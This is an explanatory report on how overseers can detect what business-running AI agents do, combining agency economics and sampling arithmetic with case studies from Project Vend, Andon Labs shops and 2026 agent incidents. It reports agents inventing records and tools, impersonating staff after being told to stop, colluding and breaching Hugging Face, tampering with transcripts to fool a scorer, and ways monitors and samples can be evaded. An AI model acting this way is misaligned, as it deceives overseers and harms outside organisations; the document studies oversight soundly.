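# Human oversight of a developer's AI that does business through many companies: what can and cannot be detected

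## What a principal can learn about an agent it cannot watch

Human oversight of an AI agent means that people check what the agent does and can correct or stop it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending messages, signing orders or moving money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which is the developer when a developer runs its own AI on its own account. Oversight gets harder when the agent does business through companies, because each company is a legal entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and each has its own books. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem for decades in human agents such as managers and brokers, and most of what anyone can say about AI agents here starts from their work.

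In this invented example, a developer lets its AI run forty companies that buy, sell, lend and hire, some of them from each other. One brokers freight, another imports kitchenware, and a third does little except lend to the rest. Ten human overseers watch the group, which books 10,000 transactions in an ordinary week, or 1,000 per overseer. At five minutes each, an overseer would need 83 hours to read her share. One of the transactions is a $40,000 payment from the freight broker to the kitchenware importer for "advisory services". No public evidence shows a developer running such a group, and the numbers are only meant to make the arithmetic easy.

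### Hidden action and what it costs

Economists call the overseers' difficulty hidden action, meaning that the agent does something its principal cannot observe directly and must infer from results or records. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided the cost of such a relationship into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching the agent and restraining it through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee its good conduct or compensation for bad conduct. For example, a manager bears a bonding cost when he hires an independent auditor to vouch for his accounts. The residual loss is the money value of the gap that remains between what the agent decides and what would have served the principal best.

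In the example, the overseers' salaries are a monitoring cost, and so is the good business that a spending cap prevents. The AI has nothing of its own to put up as a bond. An eleventh overseer is worth hiring only if she prevents more loss than she costs, so a developer that reasons this way will stop hiring while some bad deals still go unnoticed. It also counts only its own losses, so it leaves out what a supplier loses when one of the forty companies cheats him, unless he sues. Kolt (2026) makes the general point in *Governing AI Agents*, a law-review article that applies the economics and the common law of agency to AI, that an agent can serve its principal faithfully at other people's expense.

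The usual remedy for hidden action by human agents is to pay for results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate this with a gold mine that yields $2,000 in a good period and $500 in a bad one. Hard work raises the chance of a good period from one third to two thirds, but the owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a flat wage, the miner does not work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good period gives the miner enough reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 without any monitoring. Rauba and colleagues want AI researchers to apply the same methods to systems in which one AI agent assigns subtasks to others.

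Kolt doubts that incentive pay carries over to AI agents. They do not by default care about money, and an agent that did care about its own resources would have exactly the conflict of interest that agency law tries to remove. He adds that the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence, which a bonus cannot fix. A developer can reward good results in training, but if it cannot verify them, it rewards whatever looks like a good result and still has the information problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that even an agent with the same incentives as its principal may do what the principal does not want, because the two know different things. The AI in the example might lend to a customer in good faith, unaware that the developer's lawyers are about to sue him.

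### When a further record is worth having

If overseers rely less on rewards, they have to rely more on records, and they need a way to tell which records are useful. Holmstrom (1979) supplied one in *Moral hazard and observability*. In his model, the agent privately chooses an action *a*, which combines with chance to produce an outcome *x*, and the principal sees only *x*. One of his examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. When the machine breaks down early, the owner cannot tell poor work from bad luck. With the values Holmstrom picks, the best contract based on running time alone gets half the effort the owner could get by watching the repairman.

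Now let the principal see a further signal *y*. In Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of lecture slides on the result, the condition is that *y* adds nothing exactly when *x* is a "sufficient statistic" for *x* and *y* together, given *a*. In symbols, the joint probability splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

and *y* appears only in the factor that does not depend on the action. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb put the same principle in terms of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the agent did one thing with how probable it is if the agent did another. A signal has value if and only if it changes that ratio. Holmstrom stresses that even a very imperfect signal can qualify.

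The result has exceptions. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring when the agent is indifferent to risk, or when the payoff already reveals the action. A later paper, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, contains cases in which the principle fails because a mathematical shortcut in the original argument is invalid, but they depend on an exact coincidence of parameters. A more important limitation here is that the theorem concerns pay, and a developer does not pay its AI. The statistical part of the theorem still applies. A record that does not change the overseers' estimate of what the AI did gives them no reason to act differently.

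That rules out much of what is called reporting. A dashboard that charts the forty companies' profits adds no information, because the overseers already have the figures. A bank statement does add information if they learn from it that the importer's entire profit for the month arrived on the last day, from the group's own lender.

### Four questions and three kinds of evidence

The overseers can ask four questions about the $40,000 payment: who acted, with what authority, what the agent did, and for what purpose. Answering one of these may not help answer the others.

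Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and for which principal. The AI that runs the group may have created other agents to do the freight broker's purchasing, and those agents may have created more. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from a human to an agent and from that agent to others. Kolt explains that under the common law, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if he reasonably believes that his principal consents. It is an open question whether an AI's subagents should report only to the AI that made them or also to the human at the top. Kolt notes that the human may know far less about the subagents than the AI does.

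The instructions that give an agent its authority are often vague. Kolt borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform, which kinds of transaction or which customers. If the overseers told their AI to "keep all forty companies solvent", the payment to the importer may or may not be within its authority, and they could not determine which even from a complete log.

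The purpose of a payment is even harder to establish. The same $40,000 could be a fee for real advice, a disguised loan that keeps the importer in business until its bank has looked at the accounts, or a mistake. The overseers' evidence comes from the agent itself, from its counterparties, or from independent records, meaning those kept by someone whom neither the agent nor its companies control.

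| | The agent's own records | Counterparties' records | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Log entry for the order, down to the subagent | Name of the company, seldom the software behind it | Account holder and the login that the bank accepted |
| With what authority | Instructions and spending limits | Whatever authority the agent claimed | Bank mandate, register of directors |
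| What the agent did | Orders, invoices, ledger entries | Matching invoices, delivery notes | Transfers of money, customs clearances |
| For what purpose | Reasoning text, which may be inaccurate | What the agent told them | Almost nothing |

The right-hand column is the most trustworthy but the least detailed. The bank knows that $40,000 moved between two accounts on a Tuesday, but the agent wrote the words "advisory services" in the payment reference. A confirmation is also no longer independent if it reaches the overseers through the people or software under review. This was the weakness of the bank confirmations at Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020. LaCroix lists "non-verifiability" as a separate gap, in which the parties can observe an action but a court or regulator cannot verify it. For example, an engineer at the developer may read the AI's log and be satisfied,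 while an auditor who cannot tell whether the log is complete has no grounds to be.

The middle column needs the most care in a group like this one. A counterparty's record is ordinarily good evidence because the counterparty has its own interests, so a buyer who never got the goods will not confirm that he did. Suppose the overseers believe that one in ten sales of some type is a sham, and that an independent buyer confirms 98% of genuine sales and, through carelessness or bribery, 10% of shams. After a confirmation, the chance that the sale is a sham drops from 10% to about 1%. If the same AI runs both the seller and the buyer, it can confirm shams as readily as genuine sales, at 98% for both. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the chance of a sham stays at 10% after a confirmation, even though the paperwork looks the same as an independent buyer's.

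Accountants call two such companies related parties if one has control or significant influence over the other, or if both are under common control, because their dealings may not be at arm's length. The second set of books is still useful under common control. If the broker's ledger and the importer's ledger disagree, something has gone wrong, and plain error is a large part of the worry with AI agents. But the overseers should give less weight to agreement between the two ledgers.

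### How much the overseers would have to read

Suppose that 20 of the week's 10,000 transactions are irregular, and that an overseer who reads an irregular one always recognises it. A random sample of 100 misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − 0.002)^100, or 82%, so it has about an 18% chance of catching at least one. By the same formula, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 1,500, or 1,390 if no transaction can be drawn twice. Reading 1,500 would take each overseer twelve and a half hours a week, which is feasible, but on average the sample would contain only three of the twenty irregular transactions, and the other seventeen would go through.

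How the overseers draw the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose the companies are equally busy and all twenty irregular items sit in one of them. If the overseers pick four companies at random and read everything, they read 1,000 transactions and have a 10% chance of picking the company with the irregular items. If they draw 1,000 transactions at random from the whole group, they have an 88% chance of drawing at least one irregular item. These figures assume that overseers recognise every irregular item they see. But a payment for advisory services looks odd only to someone who knows that the importer has no advisers, and people learn such things by reading all of a company's transactions. If overseers recognise only half of the irregular items they see, the sample they need for a 95% chance of finding one roughly doubles.

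An automated monitor can read all 10,000 transactions, but it will raise false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of irregular transactions and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. The overseers then get about 118 alarms, 18 from the 20 irregular transactions and about 100 from the 9,980 proper ones. More than five in six alarms are false, even though the monitor's error rates sound good, because proper transactions outnumber irregular ones by 499 to 1. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1% would remove about 90 false alarms, while raising the catch rate to 100% would add two real ones. An overseer can easily check twelve alarms a week, but at a million transactions a week and the same rates, each overseer would get nearly 1,200 and would again have to check only a sample.

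An alarm may also come after the money has gone. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. The detection lag is the time between an agent's action and its principal learning of it. If overseers review the books weekly, more accurate reviews will not make this lag much shorter than a week.

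These figures all assume that the sample is random and that the monitor's errors are random and independent. With independent errors, the chance that a monitor with a 90% detection rate misses all twenty irregular transactions is 0.1 to the twentieth power, or effectively zero. If the twenty belong to a single scheme that the monitor either recognises or does not, the chance is 10%. This second case is more realistic when the monitor and the agent come from the same model and share its blind spots. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but warns that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

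Random sampling protects the overseers only while the AI cannot foresee what they will read. If it knows which hundred transactions they have picked, it can keep irregular business out of them, and the 18% chance that the sample contains an irregular transaction falls to zero. The AI can also evade the overseers if it knows only their selection rule. If they read every payment above $10,000, it can send the importer five payments of $8,000. Splitting payments partly backfires against a random sample. If the AI cuts each of the twenty irregular payments into ten, a sample of 100 contains at least one piece about 86% of the time, though each piece now looks more ordinary. So the overseers do best to draw the sample after the week's books have closed, by a method that the AI cannot predict, and from a list that the AI did not compile, because a sample from the AI's own ledger cannot include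 a deal that the AI never entered there.

### Whether software is easier to watch than people

Much then depends on how good the AI's own records are, and there is reason for optimism. Kolt points out that developers can build AI agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which no human manager does. The developer also knows how it built the system and what data it used for training, and it can read the intermediate reasoning that the agent writes out on the way to a decision. It can also run experiments. Kolt mentions researchers who deliberately built deceptive agents to test safeguards against them. In the forty-company group, the developer could rerun the week with a healthy importer in place of the failing one and see whether the AI still buys the advice. An employer cannot do this with an employee. The test works only if the AI cannot tell the rerun from the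 real thing.

Kolt nevertheless concludes that visibility remains limited, partly because of the volume of reasoning that agents produce. He cites OpenAI researchers who observe that agents may write thousands of words of it per action. At only 1,000 words per transaction, the group's AI writes ten million words a week, and ten people reading 250 words a minute would each need about 67 hours to read them. The reasoning may also misdescribe how the agent reached its decision. He adds that attempts to reverse-engineer language models deal mainly with "toy models" much smaller than commercial ones, though the papers he cites for this date from 2022 and 2023, so the description may be out of date. Finally, he says that people outside the leading developers know little about how these systems work or how they performed in safety tests. The developer's own engineers have this knowledge, but its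 outside auditors do not, and its board may not.

Rauba and colleagues identify three sources of private information in a delegation chain. First, an agent can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so other agents don't see what a subagent has read unless the subagent passes it on. Second, it is very hard to work out what a model computes from the numbers that make it up, even with full access to them. Third, a supervising agent usually gets an after-the-fact explanation of a decision instead of the reasoning that led to it. They argue that checking the intermediate work is a remedy only where checking takes little effort and the subagents have no motive to distort what they reveal. Their evidence of such a motive is weaker than the argument needs, at least for ordinary trade, because the most striking cases they cite come from simulations in which a model was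 threatened with replacement.

The context window also looks like a less serious limit for the developer than for a supervising agent, because the developer can store everything that every agent reads and writes on its systems, including what a subagent keeps from its supervising agent. Storage does not make the model's computations easier to understand or give overseers more time. Good logging should therefore help a lot in establishing who acted and what the agent did, but much less in establishing its purpose. Logs also cover only the developer's systems. When the freight broker hires a human driver, or buys from a company whose own AI does the negotiating, the log contains the messages between them but no record of what happened on the other side, unless the two organisations share their audit records.

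## Project Vend: a developer lets its AI run a shop

The closest documented case to the forty-company group is a single office shop in San Francisco. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its own model, Claude, run the shop as part of a project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. Anthropic was the principal, its employees were the customers, and it could read what the agent wrote. The case therefore shows what a developer can miss even with an unusually good view of its agent.

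### The shop and its tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase of the experiment, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web, set the checkout prices and talk to customers on the messaging platform Slack. It also kept notes on balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Under its instructions, Claudius had a starting balance, the amount of which is left blank in the published version, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

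Andon Labs employees restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. So the experimenters could see both sides of the shop's dealings with its supplier.

The second phase has no exact starting date, because Anthropic kept changing the setup. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes Claudius running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with machines in New York and London as well as two in San Francisco. Claudius had gained a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Two more agents joined it. Clothius designed and sold branded merchandise, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive. None of the agents could pay directly, so a person had to approve each purchase.

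### Who noticed the failures

The first phase lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch to sell at a loss. Customers do not complain that a price is too low, so someone had to compare the purchase and sale prices to detect the problem. Noticing a problem was also not enough to fix it. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but began offering them again within days.

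For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say whether any money went to the wrong place. A customer whose payment failed could have noticed the mistake, as could anyone who compared the shop's sales with its real account.

The identity episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its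 notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

That last entry matters most for oversight because a note of a meeting with the security team looks like an ordinary business record, while a story about a blazer is obviously false. Only the security team could contradict the note. Anthropic had Claudius's messages and notes but still does not know what triggered the episode.

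Two failures in the second phase involved contracts and authority. A product engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65, with the parties settling any difference from the January price in cash. American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The other failure came during a vote on a name for the AI chief executive. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. The employee then had the name changed to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had first suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive.

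| Failure | Who noticed | From which record | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost | Not reported | Net value of the shop shows the loss | Not reported |
| Invented Venmo account | Not reported | Not reported | After "a time" |
| Invented colleague | Andon Labs employee | Claudius's own messages | Hours at most, it seems |
| Claim to be human | Anthropic employees | Claudius's messages to customers | The same morning, it seems |
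| Onion contract | Another employee | Messages on Slack | Before the deal went through |
| Vote for chief executive | The project's overseers | Probably Claudius's announcement | Not reported |

People caught the strangest messages quickly because Claudius had sent them to someone who knew they were wrong. Anthropic does not name an observer or give a date for the two failures that affected the shop's money most directly. Someone may well have noticed them immediately, but the reports do not give enough information to estimate how long detection took.

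### The AI manager as a monitor

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash partly to stop the giveaways. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate Slack channel and get its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely. An overseer who followed only the discount figures would have seen a success. Anthropic published the changes without the underlying amounts, so readers cannot tell whether the giveaways fell overall. Claudius also got newer models and better tools during the phase, so it is hard to credit the manager with the improvement.

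Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. A human reviewer could therefore learn very little from its approval. If half of the requests were unwise and the manager refused only unwise ones, which is a generous assumption, an approved request would still have about a 44% chance of being unwise, compared with 50% before the review.

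The manager's figures also needed checking. In one message it praised Claudius for revenue of $408.75, or 208% of a target, and put progress toward a $15,000 quarterly target at $2,649.20, or 17.7%. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct difference is $12,350.80. Anthropic does not explain this small error. The figures also measure revenue, not profit. Anthropic reports separately that loss-making weeks became rare as the phase went on, and suggests this may have happened despite the manager.

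Sometimes Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and staff found out when they woke up. Seymour Cash had also missed the problem with the onion contract. Anthropic explains that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. Kolt had warned about this weakness in AI monitors.

Procedures worked better, in Anthropic's judgement, though it gives no figures for their effect. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares such checklists to an institution's memory, which keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. Another reason to expect procedures to work better is that a supplier's web page gives the model a price it does not already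 know, whereas a second opinion from the same model mostly repeats the first.

### What Andon Labs could read

Andon Labs also ran machines at other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and a little over $14,000 in total sales. Staff monitored almost every conversation with customers by hand, but even at this scale, the agents' messages to each other, their reasoning and their tool use produced too much text to read in full.

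The lab therefore set other AI systems to monitor the agents. To save money, it had these monitors read short, overlapping stretches of messages as they came in. The monitors often could not check whether an agent's statement was true, because the evidence was outside the stretch they had read. The lab periodically gave longer stretches of the history to a reasoning model as a second check.

Two cases show how useful each kind of evidence was. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart for human approval. When a member of the lab questioned it, it gave the program's name and a list of inputs, and it did not admit to making the program up even when he threatened to shut it down. He knew that it had no such tool, but its answers would have satisfied most outsiders. In the other case, an agent running on a smaller model produced a summary of a monthly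 safety inspection that included a date, a link and a repair to some cabinet hinges. No such inspection document existed. The agent had written in its reasoning that it did not have the file, which revealed the fabrication.

Andon Labs was better at preventing bad purchases than at judging statements. Some customers copied a lab employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks to them for $5 each. The lab lost nothing, because a person still had to approve the final purchase. But a person can approve every purchase only while there are few, and with thousands a week the lab would have to go back to checking a sample.

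### Project Deal: owners who could not see a worse result

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of employees without consulting them. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each got a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents this way.

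At the same time, Anthropic ran three more copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku.

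The employees did not notice. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Employees could see every deal their agent had made, but not the deals a better agent would have made.

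Anthropic could measure the difference because it had run four copies of the same market. This is the kind of rerun behind Kolt's optimism about software. But the buyers and sellers in every copy were Anthropic's own models. A developer that trades with outside companies can rerun its own agent but can only guess how those companies would have responded.

### Shops with premises and employees

In 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents businesses with physical premises to run. The agents act for the lab, not for the developer of the model. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the first shop "Anthropic-backed", but according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the lab pays Anthropic for the AI. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each business directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, so the lab has kept the idea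 of an AI manager.

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April with an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had a $100,000 budget and prepared the shop for opening day, but SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff. Luna controls the banking, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices, security cameras and work rosters. The lab's researchers evaluate Luna's Slack messages to employees.

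Even the shop's losses are hard to establish from outside. After five months, etailment put revenue at about $20,000, the cost of the AI at about the same, and the remaining budget at just over $60,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the New York Times, reported a loss of $62,000 after four months. If revenue and AI costs cancel out, five months' rent at $7,500 a month would leave $62,500 of the $100,000 before any wages or stock. So either the lab pays some large costs from other funds, or the money lost and the money left are mixed up in one of the articles.

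An employee's dismissal shows a different problem, which is that omissions are hard to catch. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna gave repeated warnings for months but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to look up its policies and assess the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans at the lab reviewed and carried out. The lab tries to interfere as little as possible, so it may have known much earlier. But an overseer who samples transactions won't find a decision that an agent failed to make.

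A reader online asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI decisions. Luna, the shop's AI agent, answered on Andon Market's blog in *On Running a Real Business*, writing that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to its "Board". That may be accurate, but logs are meant to let outsiders check such claims.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Eggs and tomatoes would look normal in a café's accounts, so someone had to know the kitchen to see the mistake.

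Records held by outsiders, such as a government department's correspondence, can also be wrong about who acted. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under lab employees' names because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After the lab told it to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name.

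The café's owners could at least see its finances clearly. In its first months, when Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. The lab then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days and its AI costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

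### From one shop to forty companies

Much of what went right in these experiments depended on people who were present. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius, but they also told it about the onion law and questioned its discounts. Counterparties who profit from a mistake have less reason to point it out. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when Anthropic lent the setup to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. In the forty-company group, a deal between the freight broker and the importer may have no human on either side.

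The shop was also easier to monitor because it sold physical goods. Anyone can count tungsten cubes or look at a tray of eggs, which isn't possible with advisory services or a loan. The experimenters also had access to the agents' messages. In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs acted as the supplier, so they had the supplier's side of the record too, which an outside supplier would keep private.

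Finally, the agents mostly failed through poor judgement and eagerness to please. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to satisfy a customer, and no agent refused to let the lab shut it down. So the experiments provide little evidence about an agent that hides deals from its principal. They also did not include a second company under the same control, which is the most useful tool for hiding such deals. Claudius could not, for example, hide a loss on a tungsten cube by selling the cube to a sister company at a profit.

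## The 2026 incidents: how long developers took to learn what their agents had done

Anthropic's reports on Project Vend seldom give the day someone noticed a failure. More dates are public for several incidents in 2026 in which AI developers' agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of this happened in tests or training runs, and none of the agents was doing business. But an affected company, a parliament and outside investigators have examined the two best-documented cases, so these are the most useful evidence so far on the detection lag for AI agents.

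### Hugging Face: six weeks of warnings

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into its systems and copied four private code repositories, among other things. OpenAI explains in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and most of the agents ran on a research model that it did not intend to release.

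OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, and this grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

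The service stopped working late on 4 July under the load of the agents' activity. The next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the old board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

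Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the test about five and a half hours later, but the company still did not suspect a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

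OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to detect it. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July, although it knew only what they did on its servers. OpenAI had already received an alert about the same kind of test two weeks before the attack began.

### What investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined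 the attack.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. At first OpenAI gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the board. To check whether anything was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and records of a little over 90% of that activity.

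An auditor can use the same test on a company's books by looking in the ledger for each payment on a bank statement. The test is strongest when nobody could have altered both records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, the agents had administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted or changed messages but cannot rule this out.

The transcripts had gaps too. Some ended early, and an agent's recent history could disappear when its working environment restarted. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. Some agents had also exchanged files on outside services, and the copy of the board did not include those exchanges.

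Other entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had disguised actions so that the transcript recorded one command when the computer had run another. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but a more skilful disguise would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two accounts seem compatible only if OpenAI means different logs or different attempts.

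From these records, METR could tell quite well who had acted. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. METR could often trace a message to the individual agent that wrote it.

It also found a delegation chain that no human had started. One agent on the board, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that led back to this agent. OpenAI's staff had instructed each agent to attack one target by one specified route. Many agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway, often to help the others.

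The purpose of the attack is less certain. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for the answers. OpenAI also reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. So the agents that went looking for help mostly had tasks they probably could not do honestly. That would have given them reason both to steal answers and to fool the scorer, so it doesn't show which motive was stronger.

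The agents' written reasoning was unusually frank, and they made no apparent effort to disguise it. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, and they wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts. An agent that expected its overseers to read its reasoning might be less frank.

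METR could not read this much text itself, so it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not notice them lying but is not confident that it would have. Project Vend had the same weakness, because the AI manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised.

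OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions that the investigation could cover, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's own report contains no reasoning from its employees either. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue may have been the most consequential one before the attack, and outsiders still do not know why the staff made it.

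### The Medicare portal: twelve weeks

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data.

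OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of past tests and training runs. OpenAI then took four more weeks to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI explained this second delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". The email arrived on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first read it almost 36 hours later.

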